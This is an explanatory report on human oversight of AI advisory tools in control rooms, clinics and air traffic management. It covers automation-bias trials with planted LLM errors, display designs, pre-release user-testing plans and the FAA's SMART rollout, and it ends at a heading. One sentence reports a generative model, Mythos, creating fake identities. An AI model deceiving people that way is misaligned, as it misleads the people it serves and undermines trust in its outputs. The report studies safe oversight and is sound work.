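| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Each suggestion was a single grade, so automation bias can be strong even without persuasive text.

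*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a similar test with an LLM, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their results. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

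Graders scored the quality of each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. These averages include the three cases in which the researchers planted no errors. If the two groups scored the same on those cases, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points.

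The trial was small and used a model that is now old. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none, though other studies suggest it is. Stein describes a randomised study from 2023 in which accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, while systematically biased AI left it 11.3 points below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports the same pattern among 223 healthcare professionals in a simulated diagnostic study.

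Even so, these figures do not rule out using the tools. With the smaller benefit in the 2023 study, a hospital would still gain on average if fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice, since 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. But that average would include patients whom clinicians misdiagnosed with the tool and would have diagnosed correctly without it.

Another objection is that the person may perform worse than the model. An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 suggests that AI could soon give better care than physicians, and that physicians who oversee it might make the care worse, Medical Economics reports. This can happen when people overturn good advice. If a model is right in 94 cases out of 100, and a physician corrects three of the six errors but also overturns three right answers, the total stays at 94. Designers therefore need to know how often people correct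 the model's errors and how often they overturn its right answers. The argument is weaker for a control room, where the operator may see or hear something that isn't in the model's data.

Operators' own predictions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In cockpit simulations that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. The medical trials are also limited, because most randomised studies of LLM support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A patient in a written case does not get worse while the physician thinks, so these trials do not reproduce the demands of overseeing a real tank, where the level keeps changing.

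### Explaining the machine and explaining the process

Designers often propose explanations to correct misplaced trust. Bye borrows a distinction from Skraaning and Jamieson, who studied conventional automation. "Seeing-into" transparency explains the automation itself, while "seeing-through" transparency explains its function and use. For a controller that keeps a tank at its target level, the first might be a display of the controller's equation and settings. The second might be a display that the operator can compare with the tank: the controller has opened the inlet valve to 60% because the level is 10 centimetres low, and the level should reach the target in four minutes.

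Bye does not expect AI to offer the first kind, because AI is a black box. He thinks the second may be possible if the system explains the reasons and judgement behind its conclusions. But an LLM's explanation may also be wrong.

A published example from Spitzer and colleagues shows how easily this happens. The patient had a mass in one eye, and surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. The case description gave no laboratory result. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread, but its explanation listed the operation under the heading "Pathological Confirmation". A hurried reader could think a laboratory had confirmed the cancer.

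Overall, the experiment's results still support giving explanations. The researchers divided 101 American radiologists into four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked without an LLM. Of the other three, one saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, one saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no LLM (95% interval) |
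|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to find and correct the LLM's errors. The gains in overall accuracy support this less strongly than they appear to, because the step-by-step advice was also right in one more case out of 20 than the diagnosis alone. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage of step-by-step advice over the diagnosis alone was no longer significant at the 5% level.

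The 2023 study isolated the effect of wrong advice, which explanations did little to reduce. Clinicians who saw biased AI without explanations were 11.3 points less accurate than when unaided. With explanations they were 9.1 points less accurate, which was not significantly better. The two results are compatible because explanations can raise average accuracy when most of the advice is good and still fail to protect people from the bad advice.

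The ranked list is also relevant to cockpits, where the pilots' federations want AI to present options. The radiologists' list included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases but gave them no clear benefit. Unlike a diagnosis, a choice of diversion airport may have several acceptable answers, but the result is still a good reason to test lists before requiring them.

A safer explanation would consist mostly of material the model did not write. In the tank example, conventional software could show the readings from both level sensors and the flow meter beside the sentence about the leak. Stein similarly wants every AI finding to link to the document or requirement behind it. This should help because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. However, links don't help operators notice what the AI has left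 out.

### Showing uncertainty

Qazi's team later tested a warning display in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The researchers gave six cases to 72 physicians trained in AI, offered optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group of physicians saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three LLMs of different families.

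The group with the display scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received flawed advice, so the trial tests the display as a remedy rather than repeating the first experiment. It cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, which probably did more because it varied from case to case.

Planted errors may be unusually easy for such a display to catch. The researchers inserted them by hand, so the three other LLMs were unlikely to make the same ones. An LLM's own errors may come from gaps or common mistakes in its training text, and models from other companies may have learned from similar text. The models could then agree on a wrong answer, and the display would show a green light for it, which would be worse than showing no light. Before using this design in a control room, engineers should collect the assistant's own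 errors on realistic cases and count how many get a green light.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Another approach is to hide the LLM's advice until the operator has recorded an opinion. If the operator has already chosen "sensor fault" from a short list of causes and the LLM's answer is a leak, the operator will notice the disagreement and have a reason to look at the second sensor. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which design features that made people think for themselves significantly reduced over-reliance on AI.

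Forming an opinion before consulting the system only partly protects an operator from being misled by it. Stein reports that in controlled studies of clinical decision support, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the system in 6% to 11% of cases. Most of those systems were much older than LLMs, and an LLM's fluent argument might change more minds than a bare suggestion would.

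The method also takes time, and a tired operator may click the first cause on the list just to make the advice appear. It suits decisions that operators make a few times a shift. It would be a nuisance, and possibly dangerous, in an alarm filter, which they use continuously during a disturbance.

### Keeping the model to approved procedures

Designers can also limit what the model may recommend. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (*NuHF-Claw*, 2026) built a prototype for nuclear control rooms where operators work through computer screens, and tried it on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. A neural network first identifies the event from 33 plant readings. The software then finds the written procedure for that event and maps each step to the screens and buttons the operator will need. This map limits the prototype's LLM to suggesting steps that exist.

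Two more programs estimate the risk of human error. One simulates the operator's perception, memory and movements to predict how long the steps will take. The other uses an LLM to estimate how much the working conditions raise the chance of a mistake. A "safety gate" combines the two estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the system may only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator must approve each action.

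The map prevents invented steps, but the wrong procedure will still be chosen if the neural network misidentifies the event. The operators need a separate way to confirm which event they are dealing with.

The gate is less convincing. It requires the operator's approval when that operator is overloaded and therefore least able to check anything. In the test scenario, the system gave one operator the maximum time pressure score of 100 and two colleagues only 20 each. Sending the request to one of those colleagues would make more sense. The gate also relies partly on an LLM's estimate of risk, although its purpose is to contain LLM errors. That estimate takes up to 150 seconds, which is too slow for many emergencies.

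Xiao and colleagues say their experiment shows that the system constrains unsafe recommendations, but they report only predictions of workload and task time, and no case in which the gate stopped bad advice. The participants were three graduate students, though a later passage mentions six, and the experiment did not compare them with operators working without the system.

### When there is no time to check

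If an operator cannot check the advice before acting, the conditions for oversight are not met, and a designer could have the system withhold the advice. The system would compare the time left before a limit with the time a check takes, and stop offering diagnoses when too little time remained. None of the LLM trials above varied the time available, so this proposal is based only on reasoning.

Bainbridge concluded that aid is most useful at high workloads, which is a serious argument against a rule that withholds the system's advice at those times. Operators might also think the system had found nothing wrong if it gave no advice, so the screen would have to state that advice is being withheld and why.

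A better compromise may be for the system to show operators where to look instead of giving them a diagnosis. One of the cockpit prototypes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* uses narrower machine learning, rather than a generative model, to direct a lone pilot's attention to the relevant instruments after a startling event. The pilot gets the evidence from the instruments, so a wrong cue delays the pilot by a few seconds but does not supply a false diagnosis. Designers would still have to test for wrong cues, which could draw attention away from the right instrument.

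### Deliberately mixing good and bad advice

Bye suggests a more radical way to keep operators alert, which he calls wild. An LLM would give them good and bad advice in random order, so they could never simply accept it. The design would make use of the LLM's tendency to hallucinate. He raises the idea as a question about how to avoid turning people into passive spectators, and he reports no test of it.

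People stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Stein notes that aviation training reduces automation bias more when operators experience deliberate failures than when they only hear that failures are possible.

The experiments also show why planting errors in a live control room would be harmful. The physicians in the Qazi trial had learned to evaluate LLM output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Some operators would act on the bad advice. Others would learn to distrust all of the system's advice and reject a correct warning in an emergency, which would defeat the aim of calibrating their trust. Every planted error would also take up attention that operators might need for the plant.

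The system can correct an operator for accepting bad advice only if that advice has already been labelled as bad. Natural hallucinations would be especially unsuitable for this because nobody knows in advance which sentences are false, so engineers would have to write the errors themselves. Operators might then learn to spot the engineers' style of error without getting better at spotting the LLM's.

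The idea could work in a simulator, because errors there would not affect the plant. Instructors could use real LLM errors that experts had already identified, and tell the crew afterwards which ones they missed.

### Reviewing documents over months

Planted errors are also practical in slow work, where someone can remove them before anyone relies on the result. Stein considers a regulator's staff who use AI to summarise a licence application, check it against the rules or flag anomalies. He says direct evidence from nuclear reviews is limited because this use is new, so he reasons from other fields.

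Application reviewers have advantages over control room operators. They have time to think, several of them examine the same application, and they must justify their conclusions in writing. But none of this helps if they copy the AI's reasoning into the record. Suppose an LLM compares a long application with the regulations and lists three gaps but misses a fourth. A reviewer may spend weeks on those three and never look for another. Stein calls this an error of omission, in which people treat the lack of a warning from a machine as evidence that nothing is wrong. In an error of commission, they follow a machine's wrong finding despite evidence against it.

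Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume a colleague has checked. The same research found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. Stein therefore wants a named person to be responsible for each judgement.

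He also recommends showing the AI's uncertainty and sources, doing some reviews without AI, and having a qualified person form an opinion on safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's version. This last measure will not catch issues the AI missed if managers choose the findings from the AI's output. They should choose parts of the application for this review by how much harm an error there could do, whether or not the AI has flagged anything.

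Stein would check whether reviewers are still paying attention by tracking how often they change the AI's findings and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. The first measure is ambiguous, since reviewers will also make fewer changes if the model improves. The second is better but requires many inserted errors. A team that catches 16 out of 20 could have a true detection rate between about 56% and 94%, so a small office might need years to notice a decline.

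### The competence shadow

Siddique has a similar concern about engineers who use LLMs to look for hazards in a new design. He calls the way an AI's draft narrows what the engineer considers a "competence shadow". The engineer thinks in the draft's categories, and checking the draft takes time away from independent searching. An engineer who finds a hazard the AI missed may doubt the finding and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

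He turns this into a formula. If *a* is the share of hazards that the AI finds and *h* the share that an engineer would find alone, then one engineer who reviews the AI's draft will end up with

Q = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*,

where *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains. In his example, the AI finds 65% of the hazards and the engineer 85%. He assumes that 80% of the possible failures remain in view, 30% of the effort goes into independent searching, the engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacks, and 60% of the usual time is available. Multiplying these gives *s* ≈ 0.10, so

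Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

The engineer would have found more hazards without the AI. Siddique compares this with other ways of working:

| Way of working | Hazards found in the example |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI writes a draft, one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI does the formatting and cross-referencing | 84% |
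| An engineer does the analysis, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages use values that Siddique says he chose as illustrations and that nobody has measured in safety engineering. The formula may also exaggerate the effect of a shorter search, because it makes the chance of finding a hazard proportional to the time spent, while an engineer probably finds the obvious hazards early.

The comparison is also uneven. The 88% depends almost entirely on having three engineers. Removing the AI from that formula, with the same allowance for shared blind spots, lowers the result by only about 0.15 percentage points. The 90% is based on the engineer keeping the full time for the first analysis, while the 68% is based on a 40% cut. If managers made the same cut in both cases, the engineer who worked first would reach about 67%, and the advantage would disappear.

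The paper also contains an arithmetic mistake. Siddique states that reviewing an AI draft would match the engineer's unaided result if the AI found at least 74% of the hazards. His formula puts the threshold at about 84%, nearly as many as the engineer finds alone.

The general argument holds despite these problems, because it depends on people's judgement changing once they have seen a machine's answer, which also happened in the trials with physicians. The calculation also supports his warning about schedules. In his model, a company gains nothing by asking engineers to think first if it takes away the time to do it.

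A hazard table that engineers produced by careful analysis can look identical to one they produced by lightly editing an AI draft. Siddique therefore wants safety assessors to ask which method the engineers used for each part. The engineers could make this easy to answer by saving a dated copy of their own hazard list before they open the AI's.

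## Testing the system with real users before release

Every design for oversight depends on a prediction about what people will do when the model is wrong. Before release, the developer has to test that prediction with the kind of people who will use the system. All three industries already run such tests, but they developed their methods for equipment that behaves the same way for every participant.

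### Validating a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry calls its final test integrated system validation. Crews run a simulated plant with the finished displays, software and procedures, and the applicant checks whether the whole combination supports safe operation. This kind of test ranked first when five experts rated topics by their importance to regulatory review and the urgency of new guidance, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021).

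The NRC's review model describes how to test a system with real users before release. Participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. The applicant should not use members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews known to be good. Participants train until their performance stops improving, but they do not practise the test scenarios.

The scenarios cover ordinary operation, accidents and failures of the control room's own equipment, such as the loss of alarms or computerised procedures. Some put the crew under heavy workload, and others are meant to make people err so that the testers can see whether they recover. The NRC warns against choosing mostly textbook accidents. One of its harder examples is a steam generator tube that breaks while the radiation monitors that would reveal it are out of action. The crew has to find the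 cause from slight changes in pressure and level, which other faults could also produce.

The testers record how the plant behaves and the operators' task performance, situation awareness and workload. The applicant states which measures decide whether the design passes and the acceptable limit for each. The limit may come from engineering analysis (the crew must open a valve within 30 minutes, for example), from the performance of existing systems, or from expert judgement. If the crews fail one of these measures, the applicant has to resolve the problem before the design is acceptable.

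### Simulating air traffic

In an air traffic control simulation, controllers handle realistic traffic on working displays while staff in another room play the pilots. The testers count how many times aircraft come too close to each other, ask the controllers to rate their workload every few minutes, and often record how much the controllers talk on the radio. Controllers usually work similar traffic with and without the new tool, and the testers change the call signs so that the controllers do not recognise the flights.

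The organisation running the simulation typically sets its own criteria, such as no more conflicts than today with 10% more traffic. Aircraft rarely come too close even in a simulator, so testers can learn little about the true rate of conflicts from a few days of runs. They therefore rely heavily on the controllers' workload and on experts' judgement of how the controllers worked.

### The final test of a medical device

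The maker of an infusion pump tests the finished device in a realistic setting, usually with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, a number that comes from FDA guidance. Nurses in the test get the same training as real users and then carry out the critical tasks without help. Observers note every error and near miss, and afterwards ask the nurses what happened.

Tests with real users usually have no required pass rate. If one of 15 nurses programs ten times the right dose, the manufacturer has to find out why, and then either change the design or justify the remaining risk.

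Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a use error affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 users makes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79.

A test with 15 users has a 79% chance of revealing an error that affects one user in ten, but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects one user in a hundred.

### When each participant sees something different

The NRC wants testers to define scenarios exactly enough to present them the same way every time. When its reviewers assess digital equipment, they also look for "deterministic behavior", which the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) explains as predictability and repeatability. An LLM's output may be neither predictable nor repeatable. For example, three crews might face the same stuck valve, but the LLM might attribute the fault to the valve for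 the first two crews and to a sensor for the third. If the third crew does badly, the testers cannot tell whether the crew or the LLM's text was responsible.

Making the software give the same output for the same input would solve only part of this problem, because crews ask different questions at different moments. The nuclear method already has a smaller version of this problem. Testers play people outside the control room, such as an electricity dispatcher on the telephone, and answer from scripts. The NRC acknowledges that the scripts can't cover everything, since operators ask unexpected questions.

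Testers in the other two industries make similar assumptions. In an air traffic simulation, the controllers' instructions make each run different, but a conventional tool applies the same rules every time. Usability testers assume that 15 people will see nearly all of the interface that matters, but 15 doctors who read LLM summaries will see a tiny sample of what the tool might write.

Testers can use both recorded and live outputs. Recorded text lets every participant face the same error, while live use shows how people cope with varied answers and what they ask next. But the two can interfere with each other. If a recorded summary omits an allergy and the doctor then asks the live model about allergies, the model may answer correctly and undo the error. It is better to use an omission the model really made and restore the conversation where it occurred, so that the follow-up answer is closer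 to what a user would get.

According to an older NRC report on validation, test results should support a defensible inference about how the system will perform in actual operation. That inference fails if the vendor replaces the model between the test and the release.

### Fifteen clinicians and 150 summaries

Suppose that a manufacturer tests the record summary for the night shift in the usual way. Fifteen clinicians each use it ten times, which gives 150 summaries. If 1% of the tool's summaries contain a dangerous error, the test will include

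0.01 × 150 = 1.5

dangerous summaries on average. The chance that it includes none is

0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

In more than one test out of five, no clinician would see a summary with a dangerous error, yet the system could still pass with excellent scores for speed and satisfaction. Even when such errors appear, there will usually be too few to learn much from. The chance of getting two or fewer is 81%.

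The manufacturer therefore has to plant wrong summaries. It could include two among the ten summaries each clinician sees, for 30 encounters in all, and divide these equally among five kinds of error, with six encounters for each. If clinicians miss half of the errors of one kind, six encounters have a 98% chance of showing at least one miss. If they miss one in ten, the chance falls to 47%.

Good results from such a small test are weak evidence. If 15 clinicians each saw one planted error and caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18% (with 95% confidence, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). If 1% of summaries contained dangerous errors, up to about 18 in every 10,000 summaries could then mislead a clinician.

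### How wrong and missing information affects operators

The nuclear industry has tested crews with planted faults before. The NRC report on degraded digital equipment describes a study at Halden in which two crews each worked through five simulated accidents, four of them with missing or incorrect indications. The crews noticed the bad indications in most scenarios. When they missed one, they were concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure.

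Crews usually caught a false reading after one operator pointed it out to the others and they compared it with other instruments. Sometimes they opened a valve and noticed that a reading did not change as it should have. The faults generally confused the crews at first and slowed them down, and sometimes led them to use the wrong procedure. Operators trusted the displays less after incorrect information than after missing information. Two crews are too few for statistical analysis, but the results suggest that a test should include both wrong summaries and missing ones.

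Another experiment in the NRC report suggests which errors to include in the test. Students ran a simulated pasteuriser and had to tell a failed sensor from a fault in the process. They got fewer than half of the diagnoses right unless they had a graphical display fed by the fullest set of sensors. With fewer sensors, the display may calculate the flow into a tank from the tank's level. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated flow rises too, so the two readings agree and both are wrong. Testers of an LLM assistant should include a case like this, in which the screens support the assistant's false summary because the screens and the summary depend on the same failed sensor.

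A tool can also fail without an obvious sign such as a blank screen. At one plant, the alarm panel locked up and the crew did not notice for more than an hour, until an alarm was printed but the matching light on the panel stayed dark. An assistant could fail similarly by continuing to display an old summary.

In another study, crews lost their computerised procedures during a simulated emergency. They went back to paper and managed well, although they needed three people to run the procedures instead of the one or two needed with the software. However, they were new to the software and still familiar with paper. Crews who had relied on the software for years might have done worse, so participants should use an assistant for as long as practical before the testers take it away.

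Much of the human performance research in the NRC report, which updates a 2010 review, comes from students working with very simple systems. None of these studies involved a generative model. The report is more useful for deciding what to try in tests than for predicting how often operators will fail.

### A test plan for the record summary

| Part of the test | What the testers do | What they can learn |
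|---|---|---|
| Planted errors of several kinds | Include a wrong dose, a drug the patient no longer takes and another patient's test result | Which kinds clinicians catch |
| Plausible omissions | Leave out the penicillin allergy and keep everything else correct | Whether clinicians look beyond the summary |
| Repeated model runs | Have the model summarise each record 20 times, and let participants use it live in some cases | Which errors the model makes itself, and how users handle varied text |
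| Loss of the tool mid-task | Blank the screen in one case and show an outdated summary in another | Whether clinicians notice and can carry on |
| High workload | Interrupt with calls and add urgent patients | Whether clinicians still check when they are busy |
| Comparison without the tool | Give other clinicians the same simulated patients and the ordinary record | Whether patients are safer with the tool |

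The repeated runs also give the testers realistic errors to plant. Running the system 20 times on each of 50 records would produce 1,000 summaries. If 1% of them contained a dangerous error, the testers would have about ten examples, but an expert would have to read all 1,000 summaries to find them.

The same plan works for the other industries if the planted errors are changed. In a control room, the summary might give a sticking valve as the cause of a problem when the actual cause is a change in the feed. A tool for air traffic controllers might report that an aircraft will climb faster than it can.

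### What to measure

Speed and satisfaction are easy to measure but are weak evidence of safety. In a 2017 simulator study, Idaho National Laboratory compared a plant's existing analogue turbine controls with a new digital system, with and without an extra overview screen. A crew of three started the turbine several minutes faster with the digital system. Including the old controls was good practice because it gave the researchers a baseline. But with only one crew, the study could not measure how much crews differ, and a faster start-up does not mean that operators would notice a wrong display.

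Automation can make people faster without reducing their workload, although developers often claim that an assistant will reduce it. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues used simulated nuclear emergencies to compare conventional automation that waits for the operator's consent with conventional automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind made people faster at some tasks but did not consistently lower their workload, and it sometimes made them feel more rushed.

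Watkins and colleagues measured workload with ratings during and after the tasks, and with sensors for heart activity, brain activity and brain oxygen. The sensors detected some effects that the ratings missed. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of automation, although people who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and performed less consistently. A trust questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to judge whether a design passes.

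The main measure for the record summary should be what the clinician orders for the simulated patient. Testers should record whether the clinician opened the original record and how long it took to notice an error. They should also count how often the clinician rejected true statements, because otherwise someone who distrusts everything would get a perfect score.

### Results that would stop the release

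The manufacturer should write down the results that would stop the release before the first session, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterwards. For the record summary, any of these should be enough:

1. Clinicians make more dangerous mistakes with the tool than without it.
2. A clinician misses a planted error that could kill, and no other safeguard would have caught it.
3. Clinicians do not notice that the summary is out of date, or cannot work safely after the tool fails.
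4. The live model makes a dangerous kind of error that nobody had planned for.
5. The model's error rate multiplied by the clinicians' rate of misses is above the limit the hospital can accept.

The second condition seems strict, since someone will probably miss something, as many of the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages did. But a manufacturer that has to stop a release can still change the design, for instance by showing the coded allergies separately, and test it again with new participants.

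Showing that a tool does not increase mistakes takes more than the usual 15 participants. Suppose 15 clinicians handle ten cases each, and make mistakes in 10% of the 150 cases without the tool and 15% with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.5 percentage points fewer mistakes to 12.5 more, and the true uncertainty is greater because each clinician's ten cases are not independent. A manufacturer could call this "no significant difference" and release a tool that makes care much worse. Manufacturers should instead have to show that any increase in mistakes is below a small limit set in advance.

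The fifth condition may be impossible to meet through user testing alone. If a hospital accepts one uncorrected dangerous error in 10,000 summaries and the model makes one in 100, clinicians can miss at most 1% of those errors. To show this with 95% confidence, clinicians would have to catch all 299 of 299 planted errors, and each detection would have to be independent of the others. The manufacturer would do better to make the errors rarer or add a safeguard that does not depend on clinicians noticing them.

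### Suspicious participants

A serious objection to planted errors is that they change how people behave. Participants already know they are being watched, and the NRC warns that they may try to excel or to produce the results they think the testers want. After finding one false statement, a doctor may read every later summary looking for mistakes. In the example, two summaries in ten are wrong, compared with one in a hundred in service, so participants have far more reason to check than real users would.

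Participants' suspicion mostly makes the tool look safer than it is. If suspicious doctors still miss an allergy, tired doctors on a real ward will probably miss it too, so a bad result is more convincing than a good one. However, suspicion can also make participants reject true statements or work more slowly, which would make the tool look worse in the comparison.

Testers can reduce the effect by starting with a run of correct summaries, as in the mammogram experiment. They can also ask participants to treat the patients rather than look for mistakes, and use errors that the model really made. Testers in the room should not know which summaries are wrong, because they can give hints without meaning to, as the NRC notes. Afterwards, the testers should tell participants about the errors, ask when they became suspicious, and compare error detection before and after that point.

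The most effective remedy, planting errors at their natural rate, also takes the most time. At a rate of 1%, each clinician would have to read 100 summaries to encounter one planted error. At three minutes per summary, this takes five hours per person, or 75 hours for 15 clinicians. A compromise is to recruit more people and give each of them only one error, so that nobody learns to expect another.

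### Whether the test is worth its cost

Human factors engineers have little evidence about which of their methods are worth the cost. For *Expert Views on Criteria for Evaluation of Human Factors Methods* (2026), Awad, Begg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, two thirds of them in healthcare. The experts said they did not routinely evaluate their methods. When asked how they would, they mentioned cost, time, ease of use, whether anyone acts on the recommendations, and how many safety problems a method finds before a system goes live. One suggested counting the most severe problems instead. Another said the best method for finding risks may be so complex that nobody uses it.

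The study was not about AI, and 11 of its 21 participants were academics who were not also practitioners. Some participants preferred a team discussion after each project to a numerical evaluation. A discussion needs few resources, but the people who chose the method would be judging their own choice. Awad and colleagues suggest comparing methods where possible. For an LLM tool, a team could run an ordinary usability test and a planted-error test on the same prototype, then compare the dangerous problems each found, the hours each took and the design changes that followed.

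Planted errors would probably do well in that comparison. The manufacturer has to recruit the clinicians anyway, so the extra cost is mainly for experts to find or write the errors and score the responses. Heart and brain sensors are easier to give up. A company with little money could also avoid recruiting a separate comparison group by having each clinician treat half the patients with the tool and half without it, in varied order.

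## Putting the system into service and keeping it safe

Tests before release last a few days and involve few people, so organisations often introduce a new system in one place and extend it if it works. The FAA planned to do this with Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), an AI tool for planning air traffic flow. Limited use began around Washington on 21 September 2026. Seven weeks later the agency announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic.

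### From Washington to the whole country

In June 2026 the FAA awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company whose software airline dispatchers already used. The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will be too heavy and recommends different routes or departure times. It is meant to reduce delays, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

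Some of the companies involved thought the schedule was too tight. Steve Fulton, a senior certification adviser at the FAA, said aircraft operators were telling the agency "You're going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*.

On the day of the launch, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it could not comment on how SMART would affect controllers because it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing it (WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026)). Don Beyer, whose congressional district includes Reagan National Airport, said he had heard that controllers had received no training on it. By contrast, Delta's chief executive described the airline as "actively engaged in the development process" (ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported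 SMART Airspace Planning Tool*).

In a letter dated 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They had also heard that frontline staff had been given a few days' notice of the launch, or none. CNA reports that more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool. The FAA instead extended it to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions that month, and announced the national expansion on 10 November.

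The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period, and 10 November was day 50. Twenty-four House Democrats asked on 24 November what performance data had justified the expansion. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

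Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. He said the FAA had expanded the tool because airlines and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. When a congressman asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford said that a safety officer was working with the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. He named no benchmarks, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

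### The reply that people decide

The FAA and the developer answer most criticism by pointing out that SMART only makes recommendations. Specialists in Washington review them and forward the useful ones to the FAA's command centre in Virginia, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there can accept or reject each one, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. Airlines can also refuse a new route. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision." Controllers still keep aircraft apart, using separate equipment.

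This is a good way to allocate the task. If SMART misjudges a storm, the error will usually cause a delay or waste fuel, and controllers can still see the aircraft on their own displays. The safety claim rests mainly on a system independent of the model, as Bye recommends for nuclear plants. Dave Riley, a retired controller who doubts that SMART will do much to ease the controller shortage, also plays down the danger for this reason.

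But the reply does not cover the workload of controllers who receive the rerouted traffic. If SMART recommends sending twelve flights around a storm and into the next sector, the controller there has to separate twelve more aircraft, possibly while the storm is moving in the same direction. That controller may never see SMART's screen but still has to deal with its mistakes. The union's absence from design and testing therefore matters even though SMART's direct users are traffic managers.

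Having several reviewers also protects less than it seems to. As in the team experiment that Stein cites, each reviewer may assume that someone else has checked. Local managers may find it especially hard to reject a recommendation that two offices have already approved.

### What kind of model it is

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says SMART uses AI to predict traffic flows and identify conflicts before they occur. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), attributes "real-time predictive modeling" to the larger traffic management system that SMART belongs to. Neither document mentions a language model. Davis's NewsNation report, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, says SMART uses predictive machine learning and not generative AI.

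Warnings about hallucination therefore do not fit SMART well. The October letter supports its concern about "unpredictable behavior from AI systems" with a news report about Anthropic's Mythos, a generative model that created fake identities. A traffic forecast cannot fail in that way. It can badly mispredict a storm's path, but engineers can check it against the weather that followed.

The FAA also says that SMART "continuously updates forecasts" during the day. A frozen model can give new forecasts when it receives new data, so the model may not be learning as it runs. The two FAA documents do not say whether the model is frozen or how often the developer replaces it. An engineer would need to know both to decide how long any test result remains valid.

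### What a human factors engineer would ask to see

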